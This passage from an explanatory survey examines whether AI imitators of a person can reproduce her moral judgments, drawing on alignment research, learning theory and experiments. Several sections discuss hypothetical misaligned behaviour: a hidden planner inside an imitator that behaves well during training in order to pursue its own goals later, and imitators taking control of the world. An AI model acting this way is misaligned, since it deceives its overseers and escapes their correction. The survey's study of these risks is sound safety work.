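where $D$ is the whole record. Suppose $M_1$ starts out a million times more probable because it is simpler, but gives only 1% to each thing the person actually did, while $M_2$ gives 50%. After ten records the odds against $M_1$ are about 100 billion to one. People's recorded behaviour doesn't include taking over the world, so any model that expects them to try soon loses. What survives, Cohen said, is a planner that is "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive", because that is what people are.

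Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was, because a neural network doesn't weigh hypotheses as a Bayesian does. He pictured its training as a series of sudden insights with a lot of memorising in between. The network might first learn that people plan, and only later learn the limits, shortcuts and restrictions that shape how they do it. There could be a dangerous period before it learns them, when it can already plan.

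### The cost of accuracy, and the errors Cohen would tolerate

Wei Dai raised a different problem, which was that a safe imitation of a person is harder to produce than a generally intelligent AI. Far fewer possible programs are accurate, safe imitations, so a simple training method will take longer to find one and will need a lot of data about people in particular. An imitator also has to reproduce irrelevant effects, such as how a picture that happens to remind someone of a childhood holiday slightly changes their next decision. An AI that simply pursues a goal can ignore these effects. Wei Dai thought the same imbalance applied to values. An imitator has to get human values right to be safe, while another AI can be dangerous with little more information than that people's values differ from its own and that people will probably resist.

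Cohen replied that an imitator only has to predict people in the situations it will meet, whereas an AI planning to take over the world has to predict them in all the situations it might create. He didn't think the imitator's task was clearly harder. He also gave four reasons why moderate errors about values wouldn't be especially dangerous.

He first argued that if an imitator understood how its own values differed from the person's, it would already contain an accurate model of the person, and training would favour using that model to make the predictions. So the imitator can't detect any errors that remain, and it has no secret agenda to act on. He also thought that a small error in a model of a person usually gives a slightly different person, and that only an extreme error would produce someone indifferent to human life. He added that the people running the imitators would keep control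 of them and could offer them incentives, as employers do. Even if imitators were in charge, he expected them to pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, as people do.

All four are reasons to expect a tolerable outcome from an imitator that has someone's values slightly wrong, but they don't make Ruth's imitator more likely to answer as she would. The undetectable errors Cohen describes even make fidelity harder to achieve, because the imitator can't flag an error about her that it can't detect.

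Wei Dai also asked what an imitator would do if someone asked about childhood memories from an age that its training data didn't cover. He suggested that it might make up something plausible, and wondered whether it would later realise this and panic. Cohen said he didn't know what computation would produce the memories, though models that couldn't produce them would lose out if the task required it. He regarded such troubles as minor compared with the usual risks from AI, provided that the people in the training data were well adjusted. But an imitator may have no access to a memory that the real person has, so its answer can sound entirely like that person and still be wrong. Ruth's reaction to Z may depend on something equally private, like a year she spent doing dull work that she didn't mind.

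### Why an imitator probably wouldn't cause human extinction

Cohen developed his side of the argument with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025). They start from the facts that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely bad imitation on both counts, and easy to recognise as one. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a very careful argument. They examine six arguments and reject them all.

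One argument is a version of Krueger's. Cohen and Hutter grant that a person may sometimes happen to choose the best possible action. But a model has to explain all of the data, and "people act like people, except in these three kinds of situation, where they act optimally" is an awkward explanation. They also think the argument confuses two kinds of competence. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is competent in the ordinary sense. An AI that seizes the world's resources to make sure the paper is perfect is doing something different, which nobody has ever seen a person do. If a small change to the model would explain the data better, training will probably make that change. This suggests that Krueger's dangerous period will end, though it doesn't show that the period never happens.

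Another argument is about a hypothetical planner hidden inside the imitator, which behaves well during training so that it can act on its own goals later. During training, another part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and the planner must always pass that answer on unchanged. Cohen and Hutter point out that passing on an answer requires no planning. Training would tend to replace the planner with something simpler or put its part of the network to better use. The planner couldn't prevent this, because its only useful choice during training is to approve the answer. Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive.

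They also consider a model trained on stories about AIs taking over the world that then continues one of those stories. The model would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the plan it wrote would work only in the story.

### Smaller departures from the person

Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on how far the failure departs from human behaviour. Causing extinction conflicts with almost everything people have been recorded doing, but accepting the repugnant conclusion doesn't. Tännsjö accepts it and most people don't, and both positions are recognisably human.

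Suppose two candidate models of Ruth give the same answer to every question in her records, but one would give up a step in the argument and the other would accept Z. In Cohen's formula, each record then contributes a factor of exactly 1, so no number of records changes the odds between the models. The choice depends on the learning method's initial bias. A bias toward short descriptions could favor the model that accepts Z, because "accept whatever follows from what you have already accepted" is much shorter than any accurate description of Ruth. This would be a milder form of Krueger's problem, in which the imitator learns how Ruth reasons before it learns when she rejects a conclusion. Everyday records would do little to correct it, because they probably contain few cases in which she refuses a conclusion that follows from her own views.

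A large language model may have the opposite preference, because it was trained on many people's refusals to accept such conclusions. But those refusals came from other people, who had their own reasons.

In another paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues give a further reason for caution in unfamiliar cases. They find that when the setting is uncertain, a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions the person would be unlikely to take, and that an AI pursuing a reward can exploit this even if it has to stay close to the imitator. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

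Cohen's reassurance about lazy, sensible imitators is also limited in the case of QACI, which makes a prediction of what a person would have written the goal of a powerful AI that has no human laziness. A small error about Ruth's values is harmless in an imitator that acts like a slightly different Ruth, but in QACI it would become part of the goal that the AI pursues as hard as it can.

### Armstrong on extending values to new cases

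In 2026, Armstrong argued that values are harder to extend to new cases than facts are, because nothing corrects a bad extension of a value. If an AI extends a factual concept badly, its predictions fail and it can change the concept. It can even stop using a concept like "human" and predict the movements of atoms instead. But nobody would want it to drop "human" from its values, and it cannot learn from observation that it has extended the concept wrongly.

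Imitation partly avoids this difficulty. Even if there is no ground truth about whether Z is better than A, whether Ruth would say so is a fact about her, and an imitator that gets it wrong can learn from her correction. This works only when someone can ask her, so Armstrong's problem remains for the views she would hold after a long reflection.

Armstrong distinguishes three ways of extending a concept. In naive generalisation, a system simply applies what it has learned to new cases. His example is an image classifier that seems to tell wolves from huskies but has learned to look for snow in the background. In guided generalisation, people correct the system when it goes wrong. In explicit generalisation, the system extends its concepts reliably by itself, as he thinks people do. Behavioural cloning of Ruth's everyday answers would be naive, and an imitator that sends hard cases back to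 her would be guided. Armstrong doubts that guidance is enough, because people would be supplying judgments the AI had failed to reach itself, and it might learn to hide its failures before it learned to avoid them.

In his account, a person facing a strange case first notices that it is strange, then works out which features matter, and only then weighs them. He thinks language models are good at the weighing, since they can compare how different ethical theories would treat a case, but tend to accept whatever description they receive. A description can determine the verdict, because leaving out the central facts can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal.

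To illustrate the point, Armstrong adapted an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural covering. A listener then grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and says that this one isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Armstrong asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 who was right. The model answered that the fellow was human. Its answer mentioned Diogenes and suggested that the listener would have done better to bring a plucked bird, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was a plucked bird.

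This is an anecdote about one prompt and one model. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, as he intended, but he reports no human answers for comparison. Many people would probably also take the "fellow" for a man. If Ruth would not realize that it was a chicken, a faithful imitator of her should make the same mistake.

One commenter thought the test showed something about language rather than generalisation. People who watched Diogenes could see from an enormous amount of visual detail that he was holding a chicken, but a model given only the phrase "a featherless biped" gets perhaps 83 bits of information. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes might fix this example, but expected it to fail on others, as he thinks self-driving cars do. The objection has less force in Ruth's case because nobody has seen Z, so Ruth and her imitator would both have only the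 description.

The same commenter asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong hopes to test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. He hasn't yet published a way to do it. Another commenter agreed that language models generalise worse than people but thought critics exaggerate the gap. This commenter also warned that getting better at generalising skills doesn't make a system better at generalising values. Armstrong accepted the warning and said this was the problem he wanted to solve.

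Someone else asked whether he just planned to collect transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems and train a model on them. He said no. Transcripts would help with the weighing, but people don't notice that a case is strange, or that its description is missing something, by talking it through. If that is right, an imitator trained on Ruth's written answers would learn her arguments much better than her sense of when an argument has gone wrong.

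### Whether an imitator can follow someone who learns for months

Everything so far concerns how Ruth would answer now or after a conversation. In 2025, the alignment researchers Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes argued about whether imitation could also capture how a person changes over months. Wyeth had proposed recording a careful person working with a slightly smarter AI adviser, training an imitator on the recording, and repeating the process with the imitator in the person's place. He relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of the imitation step, and treated unfaithful imitation mainly as an engineering problem. But he still put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25% even if everyone did everything right, partly because the imitated person might go insane.

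Byrnes thought imitation could closely copy a person as they are at one moment but couldn't reproduce how they work out new things over weeks and months. Wyeth answered that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Suppose someone trains a network similar to a language model on a record of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster, then freezes the network and asks it to keep improving until it plays far better than any human. Byrnes was sure it would fail. Wyeth agreed about present methods but thought a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero had.

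Developers could add a separate learning method to the imitator. Byrnes objected that the result would no longer be a pure imitator, so the safety argument for imitation wouldn't cover it. He gave the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning from its score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth said he instead meant an imitator that learns as the person does because learning is part of what it imitates.

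Byrnes (2026, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*) thinks that language models are good at imitating "Joe today", and also Joe after a month of studying an introductory subject. He doesn't think they are good at imitating the process that takes Joe from one to the other, at least not in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about. He accepts that an ideal learner that could consider every possible program would find the one that learns as the person does. But a real language model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) are fixed after training, so its temporary activity would have to reproduce what happens in a system whose weights change over millions of steps.

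Byrnes imagines a model trained on no linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He says nobody has run this experiment, but he predicts that the model couldn't build on the textbooks, because each sentence relies on ideas that the model would have to work out again every time it produced a word. One commenter replied that the model could write itself explanations, and that training might teach it to write ones it could understand quickly. Another cited recent methods that turn a document directly into changes to a model's weights, but Byrnes didn't count these as the kind of learning he meant.

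If Byrnes is right, how well a language model can imitate Ruth depends on where her reflection leads. A month with the existing literature would lead her to a view that philosophers have already described. The model can imitate someone who holds any of those views, but it would still have to work out which one she would choose. If she arrived at a new moral idea, the model would probably not reach it.

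Designs like QACI try to avoid the need for long learning by having a person work one day at a time and pass on notes. But Byrnes doubts that notes can replace learning in people. Someone who had spent weeks on linear algebra couldn't save her earlier self much time by sending back her notes, because the earlier self would still have to learn the ideas in them. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Christiano in 2018, when he asked how people who can learn algebra in a day, and then stop existing, could invent a method that depends on advanced calculus. If Ruth needs a month to understand an insight about population ethics, she might never reach it through a chain of separate days, even if the AI predicted each day perfectly.

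## What learning theory guarantees, and where the guarantees stop

Behavioural cloning trains an imitator of Ruth to reduce its average KL divergence from her on the training questions. If that average is small, the imitator's answers to new questions from the same mixture will usually be close to hers. But the average can stay small even if the imitator answers a rare kind of question very differently from her, and extreme value questions make up very little of anyone's recorded life.

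### A good average and a bad answer about Z

Write $e$ for the average divergence over the training questions. Take some group of questions, such as those about enormous populations, that makes up a fraction $p$ of them. Write $D_{rare}$ for the average divergence within this group and $D_{rest}$ for the average over all the other questions. Then

$$e = p\,D_{rare}+(1-p)\,D_{rest}\;\ge\;p\,D_{rare},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{rare}\le\frac{e}{p}$$

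The inequality holds because KL divergence is never negative. It can't be tightened without further assumptions, because an imitator could match Ruth exactly on every other question and make all its errors in this group.

Suppose $e$ is 0.01 nats and one training question in a thousand is about enormous populations. The divergence on those questions could be as high as 10 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the two probabilities of any answer can differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ when the divergence is $D$. Across all the training questions, the gap averages at most 7 percentage points. For 10 nats the limit is 224 points, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100. Bretagnolle and Huber's sharper inequality only lowers the limit to 99.998 points.

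An imitator could reach this worst case by matching Ruth perfectly on 999 of every thousand questions and almost always accepting Z on the other one. If Ruth always rejects Z and the imitator rejects it about once in 22,000 attempts, the divergence on that question is 10 nats, but the average is still 0.01. To guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points on the rare questions using Pinsker's inequality, developers would need an average of 0.00002 nats, 500 times lower. They would also struggle to confirm that they had reached it, because the loss they measure includes the randomness in Ruth's own answers. That randomness adds 0.67 nats on a question she answers 60/40, and with only one recorded answer per question, developers can't tell how much of the loss comes from it.

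If $p$ is zero, $D_{rare}$ drops out of the average. It can then take any value, even an infinite one, while $e$ is exactly zero. This is probably Ruth's situation, since her everyday records are unlikely to contain any questions about 7 × 10²⁶ people.

Developers can raise $p$ by asking her more extreme questions. If these made up a tenth of the training set and the average divergence stayed at 0.01 nats, the divergence on them could be at most 0.1 nats, which limits the gap to about 22 points. But this helps only with the kinds of questions someone thought to ask her. On other kinds, whether the imitator answers correctly depends on its inductive bias, meaning the learning method's preference among rules that fit the records equally well.

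### When the imitator always gives its likeliest answer

Even an imitator that has learned the distribution of Ruth's answers perfectly won't answer in the same proportions as she does if developers set it to always output the most likely answer. Suppose Ruth, asked whether she would give up transitivity, says yes 60% of the time and no 40%. The imitator will output yes every time. The training guarantee covers the learned distribution, so it doesn't apply to outputs chosen this way.

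The difference grows with the number of questions. If Ruth answers each of ten separate questions 60/40, she gives the likelier answer to all ten about 0.6% of the time, while the imitator always does. Many systems make a milder version of the same change by lowering a setting called temperature, which sharpens the distribution before the model draws from it. Halving the temperature from 1 turns 60/40 into 69/31.

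This can even create a value contradiction. Suppose that whenever Ruth thinks the whole argument through, she gives up exactly one of her three claims (that each step is acceptable, that "better than" is transitive, and that Z is worse than A), and that she is equally likely to give up any of them. She is then consistent every time. If someone asked her about one claim at a time, on different days, she would accept each one two times in three. An imitator that gives the most likely answer to each claim will therefore accept all three together, which Ruth never does. An imitator that samples each answer separately, accepting each claim two times in three, does better but still accepts all three about 30% of the time (⅔ cubed). To match her, the imitator has to read its earlier answers and take them into account when it gives the next one.

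### How small errors grow over a long chain of reasoning

The imitator's errors can compound because it reads its own output as it reasons. Suppose it has a 1% chance at each step of writing something Ruth would not have written at that point. The chance that it completes 100 steps without doing so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After the first such step, it is continuing a train of thought she never had. Her records may contain nothing like it, in which case the training guarantee no longer limits how it continues.

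Leaving Ruth's path doesn't have to change the verdict, since she could reach the same view by several routes. But in the worst case the imitator never gets back. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an imitator errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations the person gets into, it makes at most about $T^2\varepsilon$ errors over $T$ steps. At each step it has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of leaving the path, and it may then be wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. If that chance is 0.1% and the imitator never recovers, it spends on average about 5 of its first 100 steps off the path, and about 19 of its first 200. If it recovered from each mistake at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

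The standard remedy is to ask the person about the situations the imitator gets itself into. Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Developers run the imitator, ask the person what they would do in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the training data, and train again. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to steer a car in a racing game by copying a human player, and to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program.

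With DAgger, errors can grow in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$ if mistakes are recoverable, meaning that a mistake leads to little further error when the person takes over straight afterwards. A driver can usually steer back towards the middle of the road, but it is less clear that Ruth can undo a bad turn in an argument. In the invented conversations about Z, she became committed to whichever claim she defended first, and nothing she heard later changed her mind. DAgger also requires her to read three weeks of the imitator's notes and say how she would continue from them, and reading them may change what she thinks.

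Researchers long thought the factor of $T^2$ was unavoidable when learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from the choice of loss and from how earlier researchers had analysed the method. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one described at the start, and measured error over a whole recording instead of one step at a time. The KL divergence between two distributions of complete transcripts is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the paths the person takes. Training on complete transcripts therefore lowers their overall divergence, and if that is small, the imitator's complete transcripts must be distributed much like the person's.

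For a person who always does the same thing in the same situation, their bound is, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{shortfall}\;\lesssim\;\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

The shortfall is the person's score on the task minus the imitator's, $R$ is the highest possible total score, $|\Pi|$ is the number of rules the imitator might learn, and $n$ is the number of complete recordings. With a million possible rules and 1,000 recordings, the shortfall is about 1.4% of the maximum score, however long each recording is. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did about as well on long tasks as on short ones. Their results for generated text were similar but less clear.

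Task length stops mattering only if the person's rule is among the candidates, the total at stake doesn't grow with length, and the person uses the same rule at every step, so that longer tasks don't multiply the candidates. If every step adds to the score, the shortfall grows in proportion to length. If the person's choices are also random, as Ruth's are, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length unless mistakes are recoverable.

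The larger obstacle is collecting enough recordings of Ruth. The bound applies to an imitator that faces the same task as the person it learned from. To apply the bound to a month of reflection on Z, developers would need many independent recordings of Ruth reflecting for a month, each starting from her present views, but she can produce only one such recording.

### When a model takes its own words as evidence about the person

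A better imitator makes fewer of these errors. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes another kind, which arises when the person in the recordings knew something the model doesn't. This kind persists however much data or capacity the model has.

In the simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. But in its training data, the opened box always held the prize, so after picking box 1 it predicts with certainty that box 1 holds the prize. It makes this error because it treats its own guess as an expert's informed choice.

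Ortega and colleagues ran a longer version with five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert, who knew which was best, chose it 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs they show. Another imitator, which ignored its own choices as evidence and learned only from the payouts, ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

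For Ruth, the hidden information could be that year of dull work she didn't mind. Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to her having had such a year. If she had, she would remark that drab lives aren't so bad 80% of the time, compared with 20% if she hadn't. When the model happens to generate that remark and then treats it as Ruth's, the probability that she had the year rises to 80%, and after a second such remark to 94%. The model has no new information about Ruth, but it will go on to write as someone who is comfortable with Z.

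In the language of causal inference, the correction is to treat the model's own words as interventions, which would leave the probability at 50%. But the corrected model still has no information about which Ruth is the real one, and unless it receives some, it will keep switching between the two. The uncorrected model at least produces a coherent person who might have been Ruth. Over many runs, it will produce each kind of Ruth half the time. That spread comes from the model's lack of information about her, so the real Ruth may not waver at all, even though the spread looks like wavering.

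Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt already contains most of what the person knew. In the fix they describe, an expert who can see the hidden information says during training what they would have done at each point the model reaches. Doing this from recordings alone was an open problem when they wrote. The effect may be worse in HCHᴾ, Christiano's tree of imitators that read each other's output, because one copy can take another's guess about Ruth as something she said. Researchers have also measured drift in long outputs, which is a separate problem discussed later.

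### Why behaviour does not settle what the person wants

An imitator might try to go beyond Ruth's records by working out what she cares about and predicting her answers from that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to determine what they care about. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias. For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner with $p(R)=\pi$, because a planner can ignore $R$ and always produce $\pi$.

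The usual way out of such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found that it doesn't help. Three absurd explanations of Ruth come within a small constant of being the simplest possible:

- She wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- Her only wish is to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
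- Her only wish is to avoid what she does, and she always fails.

Any sensible explanation can also be turned into another of about the same length, in which Ruth wants the opposite of everything and always acts against what she wants. These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such a reversal takes only a short piece of code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but only as a conjecture, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones.

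The proof assumes that her behaviour is perfectly known, in which case all the explanations give the same answers. They give different answers when someone uses them to extrapolate from her behaviour. Suppose her records fit two accounts. In one, she cares most about the best things in life and reasons well. In the other, she cares about total welfare but can't picture large numbers. If she could picture them, she would still reject Z under the first account but accept it under the second.

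A complete account of how Ruth responds to every possible history would include what she would actually say after a month of reading, since that is still behaviour. No record of her behaviour, however long, can settle what she would say without her mistakes, because that isn't something she does. An imitator with a limited record has trouble predicting either.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A language model might absorb those assumptions from human writing. But they would be other people's assumptions about Ruth, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgments vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

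### Whether anyone can feasibly learn to imitate people at all

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning possible in principle but infeasible in practice. If they are right, an AI can't imitate a person faithfully even on ordinary questions. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data from the true distribution and can use any machine learning method, present or future. She only has to find a program of limited length whose responses suit the situation noticeably more often than random ones would.

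The argument is that anyone who could do this could also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. In that problem, someone draws samples from a source of data and has to decide whether some short program predicts the source perfectly or whether no short program does meaningfully better than a coin toss.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof that human behaviour can't feasibly be learned uses one symbol for two things. The symbol stands for the distribution of situations and human responses in the informal account, but for any distribution a computer can sample efficiently in the proof itself. A learning method could work on human responses but fail on some of the other distributions, and so not solve the hard problem. He also points out that replacing human behaviour with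 the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that nobody can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones, although neural networks have classified ImageNet photographs since 2012.

This seems to refute the published proof. The remaining result is that every learning method fails on some source of data, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour has a lot of structure, which a method with a suitable inductive bias may be able to exploit. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved that human behaviour is feasible to learn.

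He considers whether some part of human behaviour might be unlearnable. If a person encrypts messages with a secret key, nobody can predict those messages from data that leaves out the key, but he regards this case as unnatural. If Ruth's records never mention her year of dull work, that is a milder and more natural case.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The remaining approach is for the imitator to detect when its records leave a question open and query the person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that does this and proves that it works under stated assumptions.

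The imitator begins with a list of candidate models of the person, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities only on what the person does. Its own choices never count as evidence about the person, so it avoids the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe. At each step, it ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps a model if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. Because these are minimums, they usually add up to less than 1, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator asks the person.

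Suppose two models of Ruth remain. On an everyday question, one gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the other 88%. The minimums are 88% for yes and 10% for no, which total 98%, so the imitator asks her the remaining 2% of the time. On Z, one model gives a 90% probability that she accepts and the other 20%. The minimums are 20% for accepting and 10% for rejecting, so the imitator asks her 70% of the time. Here the disagreement between the models serves as a warning about a rare question, which the bound $e/p$ did not provide.

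If $\theta_t$ is the probability that the imitator asks at step $t$, Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\right]\;\le\;|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the prior probability of the true model of the person. Since the sum is finite, the imitator has to ask less and less often, though it may never stop completely. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model always stays among those it takes seriously, and in that case its answers converge to the person's. They also show that anything the person would have been extremely unlikely to bring about stays unlikely when the imitator acts, though this last bound is weak.

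The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking the human, not the number of questions, and the limit is very loose. In a toy example, an imitator with about half a million candidate models learned to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked the human about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or 1.5% of the time, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If every model started equally likely, the theorem would limit the sum of cubes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The actual sum over these steps must have averaged about 487 or less, because the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability.

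The proofs assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right about the person. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption infeasible in many realistic settings. If it fails, all the leading models could give the same wrong answer about Z, perhaps because they share an inductive bias, and the imitator would never ask the person. Developers also have to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. The results about the overall course of events also assume that it makes no difference whether the person or the imitator gave an answer. This may not hold for Ruth, because working out her own answer about Z could leave her with a firm view that she wouldn't have formed if the imitator had answered for her.

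These guarantees require the person to be available to answer. The formulas assign the leftover probability to whatever the person says, so if the person can't respond, that part of the imitator's behaviour is undefined. The imitator could stop, which is safe only if stopping is harmless. It could also rescale its own probabilities to add up to 100%, which in the example about Z turns 20% and 10% into 67% and 33%. If the real Ruth accepts Z 20% of the time, the imitator's probability of accepting is then 47 percentage points too high, and the theorems no longer apply.

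An answer of "I don't know" would not cause this problem, since the imitator can learn to give it. But for some of the most important questions, nobody is available to answer. Ruth can't report what she would think after a month of reflection that she hasn't done, and nobody can ask the person in QACI what they would have written on a day that never happened. Ruth could answer some of the questions in a tree of copies like HCHᴾ, but far too few. If the 1.1 billion days of thinking in Christiano's example produced questions at the toy example's rate, and each took her a day, she would need about 45,000 years.

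## Experiments that compare models and people on altered or difficult moral cases

Learning theory is little help in predicting how an imitator answers questions unlike those in its records, so finding out what real models do takes experiments. Researchers have mostly started from moral questions that people had already answered, then varied the wording, the amount of disagreement, the practical stakes, or whether they asked for a verdict or the reasons behind it. None of the cases is as remote as Z, but they show where models' answers start to differ from people's.

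### Familiar scenarios with a few words changed

Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model did well because its training text contained a lot of similar wording. They reworded 30 of the scenarios so that each looked almost the same but meant something else. Sometimes they changed a single letter, so that a man who cut off an elder's beard to "shame" him now did it to "shave" him.

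They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions ten times. The models received the same instructions as the people, including a warning that strange wording was not a mistake, but they were also shown some examples of rated scenarios. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B were general models. The fourth, CENTAUR, was the only one trained specifically to imitate people. It is Llama 3.1 70B with further training on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

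| Original act | Reworded act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the lift before an elderly neighbour can get in | …before an elderly mosquito can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | …to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | …rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
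| Sets traps to kill stray cats | …to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copies a classmate's answers in an exam | …a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

Across all 30 items, the rewording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points. It moved CENTAUR's by 1.25, Llama's by 1.18, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The models responded to some changes, and on the exam item GPT-4o-mini's rating moved more than people's did.

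The correlation with people's ratings on the original items was 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, CENTAUR and Llama. On the reworded items, it fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for CENTAUR and 0.64 for Llama. CENTAUR's extra training on human responses made no visible difference here.

The near-perfect scores are easy to reach because all 30 original acts are plainly good or plainly bad. Going by the published averages, a rater who gave the 16 good acts one rating and the 14 bad acts another would also have had a correlation of 0.99 with people. On the reworded acts, where the models scored lower, people's ratings have a correlation of 0.54 with their ratings of the original acts. Reusing the original ratings would have done as well as GPT-4o-mini, and only slightly worse than CENTAUR and Llama.

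Schröder and colleagues also ran a regression test on Llama and CENTAUR, the two models closest to people. They plotted each item's new rating against its old one and tested whether a single straight line could describe both the people and the model, as it should if the model responded to rewording as people do. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both Llama (p = 0.007) and CENTAUR (p = 0.003). The correlation between old and new ratings was also higher for Llama (0.80) and CENTAUR (0.83) than for people (0.54), but with only 30 items these differences weren't significant after a correction for multiple tests.

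Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise by similarity of text rather than similarity of meaning. Their results support this better for the two GPT models than for Llama and CENTAUR. All four models are now old (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024), and newer ones would probably distinguish a mosquito from a neighbour. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Even a model that detects every change might not rate the new act as people do.

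The rewording also increased disagreement among people. The standard deviation of their ratings rose from about 1.6 points to 2.2. The standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of an item was usually below half a point.

### Cases on which people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) focuses on disagreement. The researchers collected 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma came with about 32 judgments from other users. The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the users' share.

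On average, the share was off by 25 percentage points for the best GPT models and by 28 for Claude models. The match was good when nearly all commenters agreed. When they were evenly split, the gap for GPT models rose to about 34 points because the models often repeated one verdict, usually "acceptable".

Part of this rise is arithmetic. A model that always calls an act acceptable is off by 5 points if 95% of people agree, and by 45 points if 55% do. The growing gap therefore shows that the models' answers vary too little, not that models understand disputed cases less well. Russo and colleagues left the temperature at 1, so the narrowness came from the models' own distributions rather than from a lowered temperature.

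Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender didn't help. Pooling the answers of different models reduced the gap slightly, to 22 points overall and about 30 on the most disputed dilemmas.

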